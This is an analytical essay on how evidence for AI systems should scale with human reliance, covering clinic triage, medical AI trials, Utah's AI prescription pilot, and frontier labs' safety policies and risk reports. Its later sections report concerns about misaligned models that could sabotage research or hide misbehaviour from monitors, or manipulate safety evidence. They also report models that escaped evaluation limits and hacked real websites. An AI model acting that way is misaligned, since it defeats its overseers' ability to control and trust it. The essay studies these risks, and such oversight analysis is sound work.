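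The practices' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Experienced photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and retinal scans of the same people, and an independent reading centre graded these to provide the correct diagnoses. The system had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it, targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA in advance.

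Of 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the system detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its detection rate was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). It correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical system had detected 97% of cases. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, the lower quality of photographs taken by practice staff, and a less selective group of patients.

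So even a system that nobody checks needs people in its test, because people supply its input. The system also gave no answer for 33 patients because their photographs were too poor, and ten of those patients had the disease. If they had gone home, the system's accuracy on usable photographs would not have shown the harm. The clinic should likewise test what happens to messages its system can't classify.

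This trial was far smaller than the 60,000 cases in the table, although the practices relied on the system completely. The system gave 25 of the 819 patients a wrong all-clear, or about 1 in 33, whereas the clinic's limit for unchecked use is 1 in 20,000. Much of the difference comes from what happens to a patient the system misses. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, and eye doctors recommend an annual check for patients with no or mild disease, so a missed patient should have another chance to be diagnosed, whereas a man with a heart attack needs treatment immediately. The system also caught 37 of the 38 cases that threatened sight. The alternative was poor too, since fewer than half of people with diabetes had the eye examinations they were supposed to have.

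For tools that assist a doctor, regulators usually ask instead for a reader study, in which a group of doctors interprets the same cases with and without the tool, often weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Because each doctor's results are compared with their own, a few hundred cases may be enough to detect a useful improvement. But the conditions are unlike ordinary work. Researchers usually choose stored cases with far more disease than a doctor would normally see, doctors may be more alert than usual, and their mistakes can't hurt anyone.

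The two kinds of evidence aren't interchangeable. If doctors using a tool detect 90% of cases of a disease, the tool might have detected 60% and the doctors the rest, so the result gives a clinic no evidence for letting the tool work alone. The eye trial tested the device alone, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would correct the device or be misled by it.

### AI against physicians

Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared an AI system with physicians but didn't test them together. The system, MAI-DxO, started each simulated case with a little information, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System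 Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These large differences are good evidence that the system can work through a written case better than a generalist working alone, but they don't show how a physician would do with the system's help. In the earlier trial with GPT-4, physicians who could use the model scored well below the model alone. Physicians who get 36% of hard cases right on their own would also have little basis for spotting the 17% that MAI-DxO gets wrong.

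The simulation leaves out other parts of medical work too. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint of the study, a language model answered questions from the case file and made up plausible results when someone ordered a test that the original case didn't include. None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. The emergency cases added later are closer to ordinary practice, but they are still simulated and can't show whether patients would get better care.

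Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The study would test the system on real patients' descriptions of their symptoms but, as EconoTimes describes it, would not measure how physicians use the system's advice.

### Should evaluation focus on teams?

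In *Position*, a 2026 paper, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that AI researchers rely too much on contests between an AI and a person. They say such contests encourage developers to build replacements for people, and that researchers should instead measure how much a person and an AI can achieve together. They want evaluators to assess the final result and also whether people override the right advice, notice errors and keep paying attention. As a first experiment, they suggest comparing four conditions on real software problems: a programmer alone, an AI alone, and two ways of working together.

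Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with where AI development is heading. A clinic could reject that part of their argument and still accept the proposal, because it plans to use a nurse and a system and needs to know how they perform together. The case is weaker for unchecked use, since there is no team to evaluate once a message arrives. Kulveit and colleagues accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, need thorough testing on their own.

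They also recognise that tests with people are slow and expensive, so they suggest cheap tests of the AI alone for screening, simulated users for quick comparisons between designs, and real participants when a system is close to deployment. They acknowledge that simulated users probably show too little fatigue and bias, and in the Oxford study simulated patients failed to predict how real people would do. Simulated users may be useful for finding a bad design, but the clinic shouldn't accept an over-reliance rate measured with simulated nurses.

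### Choosing a design

The three main designs answer different questions, and their costs differ enormously.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost for the clinic | When reliance calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone, on old messages | The system's error rate | 50 hours of a clinician's time for 3,000 messages, 1,000 hours for 60,000 | Always, with more cases as reliance rises |
| Nurse with and without the system | The over-reliance rate, and whether the system helps | 500 messages if one verdict in five is wrong, 10,000 if one in 100 is wrong | Whenever the clinic counts on the nurse to catch errors |
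| Randomised field trial | What happens to patients | Months or years, usually at many clinics | Heavy reliance across many clinics, or doubt about whether the system beats present practice |

The range in the second row comes from how common the planted errors are. The clinic needs 100 of them for a reasonably precise result. If one verdict in five is wrong, the nurse can finish in little more than a day, but may become suspicious and catch more errors than usual. If one in 100 is wrong, the test is more realistic but takes 25 working days.

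A field trial at one clinic can detect only large effects. Suppose that without AI 30 urgent patients wait for every 100,000 messages, and that summary-only use would raise this to 75. A trial that randomly assigned messages to one routine or the other would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after about 87,000 messages, which the clinic receives in less than a year. But if the two routines were equally safe and the clinic wanted to rule out a 20% increase, as the Swedish researchers did, it would need about 3.1 million messages. Collecting that many would take one clinic 31 years, or 31 clinics one year.

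A single clinic therefore can't be expected to run the strongest kind of trial before buying a triage system. A supplier that sells to 1,000 clinics can reasonably be expected to organise one, and has more reason to, because a small increase in missed emergencies would harm many more people. Testing at several sites also helps show whether a result holds beyond one workplace, which a larger sample from a single clinic can't do. Schwartz and Waters distinguish between what a model can do in principle, what happens in one workplace, and patterns that hold across many workplaces. A result from one well-run clinic belongs to the second kind.

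Old messages and a planted-error test are probably enough for message-first and summary-only use, provided the clinic plants enough errors to support the over-reliance rate it claims. For unchecked use, the eye trial is the better example to follow, with frozen software, input from real patients and an independent group establishing the right answers.

### When models change faster than trials finish

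The Swedish trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. A language model released at the start of such a trial would be obsolete long before the end, so some developers conclude that trials with people are pointless.

But a clinic doesn't have to use the newest model. IDx-DR's developers froze the software so that patients would get the version researchers had tested. If a version is good enough, the clinic can keep it until a better one has passed its own test. Waiting may mean missing emergencies that the new version would catch, and the clinic has to weigh that against the risk of new errors.

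Repeat trials can also be fairly short. The developers of the eye-screening system later adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study of that version that enrolled patients at eight practices between March and November 2023. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a newer autonomous system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Studies of this size are possible because the tolerable error rate is fairly high, but they would be much too small for the clinic's limits.

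For rare errors, it helps to test the system and the nurse separately. The system's error rate can change with every release, but the clinic can measure it again overnight by rerunning a collection of old messages for which it already has the right answers. It should not share these messages with the supplier, which might tune the next version to them. The nurse's behaviour probably changes more slowly and takes longer to measure, so the clinic can reuse the nurse's results for minor updates. It should test the nurse again when the screen or the summaries change, or when the system becomes noticeably more accurate, because people may check a more accurate system less.

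This approach fails if the supplier can change the model without telling anyone. The clinic would then have 45,000 clean cases for a system it no longer uses. Its contract should fix the version, or at least require notice and enough time to rerun the messages before an update goes live.

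## Widening reliance in steps and watching it after deployment

Even if a clinic keeps the version of the system it tested, it can't prevent changes in how people use it. In staged deployment, an organisation starts by having people check every output, collects evidence from that period, and relaxes the checking only when the system meets a preset standard. Setting the standard first matters because a team that has worked on a system for months will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

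The clinic could first run the system without showing its verdicts to the nurse, who would sort the inbox as usual. A doctor would settle the cases where the two differed. At 400 messages a day, collecting the 15,000 clean cases needed for message-first use would take about 38 working days, and the 45,000 for summary-only use would take about 113. The evidence gets worse once the nurse can see the verdicts, because a nurse who repeats the system's mistakes won't report them.

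### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot made by Doctronic. The state runs a "regulatory sandbox", which temporarily waives particular rules so that companies can test new technology. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of their medicine, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The chatbot then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

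The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

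Under the original rule, the AI would begin to act without a doctor's prior approval after 250 patients. The state has since tightened this rule. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move to phase two, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the company left out injectable drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also lists pain management and ADHD drugs as excluded, although the agreement's list of allowed drugs includes ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen. About 190 medicines remain, including blood thinners and treatments for diabetes and depression. After the launch the state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used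 for headaches.

Doctronic's agreement lists the figures the company must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks for them. Legion Health's sister pilot does have pass marks, requiring more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Even that standard is loose, because a system with four disagreements in 250 requests would pass even though its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%.

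### What the first results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information on the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them.

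Doctronic publicly quotes the 97% figure, but the second physician saw only the cases that had concerned the first, so the second review could only raise the score. A second physician might also have had concerns about some of the other 91%. At either 91% or 97%, Doctronic's system would have missed Legion's 98% mark, although the two pilots cover different drugs.

The state defends the 91% agreement rate by pointing out that physicians also disagree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, 91% may be near the best score any renewal system could get. But it doesn't measure how often the AI was wrong, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness,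 the physician, much like a nurse who reads only summaries, had no answer about dizziness to review.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing local reporting, says the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. That is about a quarter, far below 72%. The two figures probably measure different things, since some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

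After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious incidents and rated no disagreement worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses. Doctronic has said there were no adverse events, but the agreement requires the company to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug may tell a different doctor.

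### What a clean run would prove

If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found none harmful, the rule of three would put the harmful-error rate below about 1 in 83 with 95% confidence.

| Clean reviews | Harmful-error rate ruled out | Chance that a system with one harmful error in 1,000 would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one, one group of medicines) | Above 1 in 83 | 78% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | Above 1 in 417 | 29% |
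| 2,250 (phase one, nine groups together) | Above 1 in 750 | 11% |

The last row assumes the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list. Testing each group separately is an improvement, because a good record on eye drops is weak evidence about blood thinners. But if the AI were exactly at the 1-in-83 limit in all nine groups, there would be a 37% chance that at least one had a clean run. The groups are also broad. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug, too few to reveal a dangerous interaction that affects one patient in 100.

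The later samples are even smaller. If the AI kept completing fewer than 67 renewals a month, a 10% sample would contain six or seven. A sample of seven would miss a fault that affected one renewal in 20 about 70% of the time.

None of this makes the pilot reckless. A patient asking for a renewal has usually taken the drug before, and a supply lasts at most 90 days, so most mistakes should be less urgent than a missed heart attack. Delays also harm patients, and all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. But the agreement doesn't require comparing the pilot with those ordinary renewals, so even a pilot with no mistakes would not show which method is safer.

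### What the critics say

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day, replying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This is a fair answer about phase one, but the board was worried about what would follow. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the company expected to fully automate refills soon.

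In its letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself establish safety, because the evaluation should also examine whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. The College also warns of automation bias among clinicians and opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence that they are safe.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum* by Michelle Mello, objected in March that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. Another objection is harder to address. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups, and a count of correct renewals would not show whether patients had missed a blood pressure check. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing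 pilot* reports that Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic's co-founder has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but the first 250 reviews would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use.

Utah has meanwhile approved three more health pilots (Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

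### Reliance that grows by itself

Utah's phases control deliberate decisions to check less. People can also begin to check less when nobody has decided anything.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve its actions one by one or let it approve them automatically. Without any manager having to change a policy, the use of full automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

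Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each action and instead watch the work, intervening when something looks wrong. That could be better oversight than approving every action. People who are asked to approve each action also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse. But the figures don't show whether experienced users stopped the agent at the right moments, and people who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may differ from those who try it briefly.

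At the clinic, the nurse might similarly stop double-checking urgent flags and spend the time on suspicious messages marked "not urgent". Patients would be safer even though the clinic would record fewer checks. This works only while the nurse can see something that might prompt them to step in. When no one checks the messages, a wrongly sorted one looks like every other message in the queue.

### Losing the skill to check

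Growing reliance matters more if people become worse at working without the system, and a 2025 study of colonoscopy suggests they may. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

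The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less attentive without it. Critics reply that the study was observational and that other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the patients may have differed. In the second period, even examinations with AI found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, below the rate before the AI arrived, which supports the critics. Lost skill alone would explain this only if the AI made up for just half of the loss. A change in workload or patients would more easily explain why detection rates were low both with and without AI.

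Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to lose a habit of searching. A randomised trial could give only some doctors the AI and later test all of them without it. Until someone runs such a trial, the study is a good reason to measure unaided skill but only weak evidence of how fast it declines. Each year, the clinic could have the nurse sort a few hundred old messages without the system and compare the results with those from before the clinic began using it.

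### Reading the logs

The easiest monitoring uses records the clinic already has. The clinic should log the time spent on each message, whether the nurse opened the original, and every override, separating upgrades to "urgent" from downgrades.

A fall in overrides is especially hard to interpret. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may well have intervened less because they had less to correct, but they would also have intervened less if they had become less vigilant.

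Suppose the clinic's message-first system makes 20 serious errors a year, the most the earlier forecast allows. The nurse catches 15, and five patients wait. The next year the nurse catches only about eight. The override log would be the same whether the system had improved or the nurse had become less careful, but two or three patients wait if the system now makes ten errors, and about 12 wait if it still makes 20.

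Reading time has a similar weakness, because it can also fall when nurses get faster with practice or patients write shorter messages. The clinic can learn more by comparing reading time with message length. A 300-word message should take about twice as long to read as a 150-word one, so a nurse who spends ten seconds on each has probably stopped reading them in full. A lack of incident reports adds little reassurance, since a patient who waited and recovered may never complain.

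### Planting errors in live work

The clinic has to test the nurse and the system separately to find out which has changed. Airports do this for their X-ray screeners. Software occasionally inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags it learns at once that it was a test, and managers can see how many fake threats each screener finds.

At the rate suggested earlier, one message in 100, the clinic would plant four errors a day, or 80 over 20 working days. Each would be one of the system's past errors with a new name and date, and software would reveal the test before the nurse phoned anyone.

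The result will probably overstate somewhat how well the nurse catches real errors, because people tend to find more of what they see often, and four planted errors a day far outnumber the 20 real ones in a year. The nurse may also come to recognise the tests, for example if an old message mentions snow in July. If catches rise while the nurse's care with other messages stays the same, the nurse may just have learned what tests look like. Using new cases helps, as does asking the nurse afterwards which messages seemed fake. The frequent errors may also keep the nurse alert, which is a good reason to continue planting them, since that vigilance might not last if they stopped.

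### A trigger for fresh evaluation

A measured rate is useful only if the clinic has decided what rate is too high. The evidence it already holds supplies the answer. With 100,000 messages a year and a limit of five late patients, *n* clean test cases support an over-reliance rate of up to

a = n / 60,000

A clinic with 21,000 clean cases can therefore tolerate a rate of 35%. Above that rate, the clinic is relying on the system more than its tests justify, even if the system performs as well as before.

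Suppose this clinic orders a new evaluation whenever the nurse follows 28 or more of the month's 80 planted errors, which is 35%. A nurse whose true rate is 25% would set off a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 50%, the clinic would almost certainly order an evaluation in the first month. A nurse whose true rate is 35% would trigger one only about half the time, so the clinic should also look at several months together. Simpler changes should trigger a review too, such as a cut in nursing hours or a jump in the number of messages.

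In Utah's newer pilots, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every case, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This limits further harm after someone has been hurt. The measures in Doctronic's agreement include agreement rates, escalations and complaints, but not how long physicians spend on a review or whether they catch planted errors. Reviewers could therefore become less careful while the agreement rate improved.

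### After an update

The clinic should test each new version of the model, even if the logs show no problems. When it reruns its old messages, it should check the individual messages on which the two versions differ as well as the total score. An update might correct ten errors about side effects and introduce one about chest pain. The total score would improve, but the nurse would be less likely to catch the new error, having learned to trust the system on chest pain. Planted errors from the old version would not reveal this problem, so the clinic needs to replace them with errors the new version makes.

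A clean rerun can also mislead. If the clinic has rejected several updates because they failed on the same set of old messages, the version that passes may have done so partly by luck. Adding recent messages to the set reduces this problem and also reflects changes in what patients write about.

The clinic should return to the last arrangement its evidence supports, usually message-first use, while it investigates an alarm or a failed rerun. It can do that only if it has kept enough staff to read all the messages. A clinic that halved the nurse's inbox time when it adopted summaries will have nobody to read the rest.

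## Judging whether frontier laboratories' thresholds track reliance

The clinic can insist on notice before an update, but the developer decides whether to train and release the model in the first place. The largest developers have written safety policies for those decisions. Four questions help to show how far a policy responds to reliance:

1. What triggers an assessment?
2. Can a change in use trigger one while the model stays the same?
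3. Does heavier reliance call for stronger evidence?
4. Has the developer committed itself to this, or only recommended it?

The policies deal with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, rather than late phone calls to patients. But the laboratories also use their own models heavily to write code, run experiments and help test later models. Like the clinic, a laboratory can find out how closely its staff check the output, so it has less excuse than a distant supplier for not knowing.

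### Anthropic's usage triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists four thresholds in a table under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Two concern chemical and biological weapons and depend on what a model could help people make. The other two, on misaligned AI systems and automated research, depend at least partly on how people use the model.

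Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. It applies when these systems are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic is concerned that they could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge their safety.

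To cross this threshold, a model must therefore be both capable and relied on for important work. A moderately capable model could cross it without changing if staff gave it more access or stopped checking its work. That makes it a usage threshold, but a vague one, because Anthropic doesn't define "highly relied on". It could mean that the model writes most of the code, or that staff approve most of that code without reading it. The clinic's trigger of 28 missed errors out of 80 is much less open to interpretation.

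The policy has a clearer usage trigger in its rules for Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. These reports cover every publicly released model. They cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition, so its use alone is enough to require an assessment.

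The word "fully" may exclude a lot. If a researcher approves each of the model's plans after a ten-second glance, someone could argue that the research is not fully autonomous, just as a supplier can call the clinic's system "advisory". A Risk Report also doesn't require any fixed amount of evidence. Anthropic has to describe its tests, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

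A model can cross Anthropic's automated-research threshold in two ways. The first tests capability: whether the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to produce even faster progress. Doubling means that two years of earlier progress happen in one. If a year's progress used to be equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, it would now have to be equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

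The second route depends on use, because a model that nobody uses can't speed up research. But it measures acceleration rather than reliance, so a laboratory can become very dependent on AI without reaching the threshold. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed level or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A laboratory that is running out of ideas, for example, could keep its old pace only because AI now does nine-tenths of the research. Its staff would depend on AI for almost everything, yet the pace would not have doubled. Anthropic's reason for the rule is sensible, since level progress is weak evidence that runaway acceleration is coming.

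### Strong evidence as a recommendation

The policy calls for more evidence as the risk from misaligned systems grows. At first, a developer can make a fairly simple argument that its models can't do serious damage. As that argument becomes harder to maintain, Anthropic expects a combination of limits on access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether a model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people. More reliance would usually create more opportunities for sabotage, so it indirectly raises the evidence required.

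The automated-research entry links evidence to reliance more directly. By that stage, AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment, and might also be good at deception. Anthropic therefore calls for "very high evidentiary standards", with careful attention to the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. The clinic has the same problem in summary-only use, where the nurse checks the system's verdict against a summary the system wrote.

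Both of these demands appear in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A separate column lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. For misaligned systems, it will report on the models' abilities and inclinations, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation but does not guarantee this. For automated research, its plans include ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of critical development work, systematic alignment assessments and outside review of its reports.

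Earlier versions of the policy promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

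Competition is a better reason for refusing to promise a pause than for refusing to promise evidence. A rival could overtake Anthropic if it stopped development for a year, but it would lose little by spending a few weeks measuring how often its engineers catch flaws in AI-written code, and it might find mistakes that were slowing its work. Meeting the very high standards could take much longer, though, because researchers might have to redo by hand much of the analysis that AI had done for them.

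### Internal use in the two Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most. They used it heavily for coding, generating data and other work, both with and without a person operating it. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, but it was fully reliable only on a much smaller set of simpler tasks.

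The February report made the likelihood of sabotage depend on reliance as well as capability. Anthropic wrote that serious harm would be very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people heavily reviewed what they did. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. The first case combines limited capability with heavy review, so it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from review. Still, the report's reasoning is close to the reasoning behind the clinic's three uses.

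Anthropic also counted innocent mistakes. An AI system that accidentally altered the results of safety research could mislead staff as badly as one that did so on purpose. With these mistakes included, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

By August, staff were relying on AI more. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. Like the agreement rate at the clinic, this figure doesn't show whether people examined every line or approved everything unread.

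The August report also described a model that Anthropic keeps for internal use and calls Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5, a less capable model, scored 50.3%. Outsiders can't test Model 2 or see how Anthropic's staff use it, so the August report is almost their only source of information about the model and its use.

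The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its individual arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. It did not give heavier use as the reason. The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how much depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model could hide bad behaviour from the people and tools that check it, finding no misbehaviour would be weak evidence that there was none.

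Anthropic's treatment of mistakes seems to track reliance less closely than it did. Mowshowitz reports that the August threat model excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes", which the February version included. Anthropic may have wanted a tighter definition, since misalignment and incompetence have different remedies. But a team that stops reading AI-written code is exposed to both. If a model accidentally breaks a safety test so that every later model passes it, the result can be dangerous without anyone having intended harm.

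Mowshowitz supports this argument with a recent case. A chain of failures at OpenAI ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mowshowitz thinks most of the damage along the way was incidental, including accidental corruption of OpenAI's training process. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic's staff noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted them to review their records. The August report also disclosed that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources in one case, which is close to the situation the "highly relied on" threshold describes.

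The Next Web considers a different disclosure the most serious. In May 2025 Anthropic began to deploy models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on conversations with contractors, which numbered about 133 million. The capability trigger had worked, in that Anthropic recognised a more dangerous model and added a safeguard, but Anthropic did not fully know where people were using the model.

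Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment analysis. Mowshowitz notes that this review raises one of the commentary's concerns, that training may have made the models look better on the alignment assessment without making them safer. It is encouraging that the review was critical and that Anthropic published it. But Claude is a poor independent check on an assessment of Claude models, because the reviewer could have the same fault as the model under review.

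### METR and the factor of two

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's analysis of misalignment. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither.

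METR had far more access for its November work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagrees about the automated-research threshold, which METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions. Publicly, Anthropic reported that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than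 "less than two".

The measurement is too uncertain for a gap of 0.03 to be meaningful. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. The wording mattered because, under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for any report with significant redactions. By placing itself just below the threshold in August, Anthropic kept such a review voluntary, although it gave METR access anyway.

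METR at least had a number to dispute. With a threshold such as "highly relied on", nobody could have calculated a figure like 1.97 for Anthropic's models from the same private data. A numerical threshold invites arguments about the second decimal place, but it also lets an outsider show that a company is close to it.

Readers still have to take much of METR's case on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which may well be sound, was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be read in more than one way, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included alongside public ones.

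The threshold doesn't measure what the acceleration implies about reliance. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubling how much help researchers must be getting. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so doubling its pace through methods alone requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

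Cotra calls these rough estimates very uncertain. But if AI lets a researcher do ten days' work in one, the researcher has about a tenth as much time to think about each piece of it. On the curve used earlier for the nurse, cutting checking time to a tenth reduced the share of errors caught from 95% to 26%. That curve may not fit engineers, who can use automated tests and other AI models to help. But if AI also wrote the tests, the engineers are relying on it twice, however good the tests are, and a risk assessment should count both instances.

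### After Anthropic met its threshold

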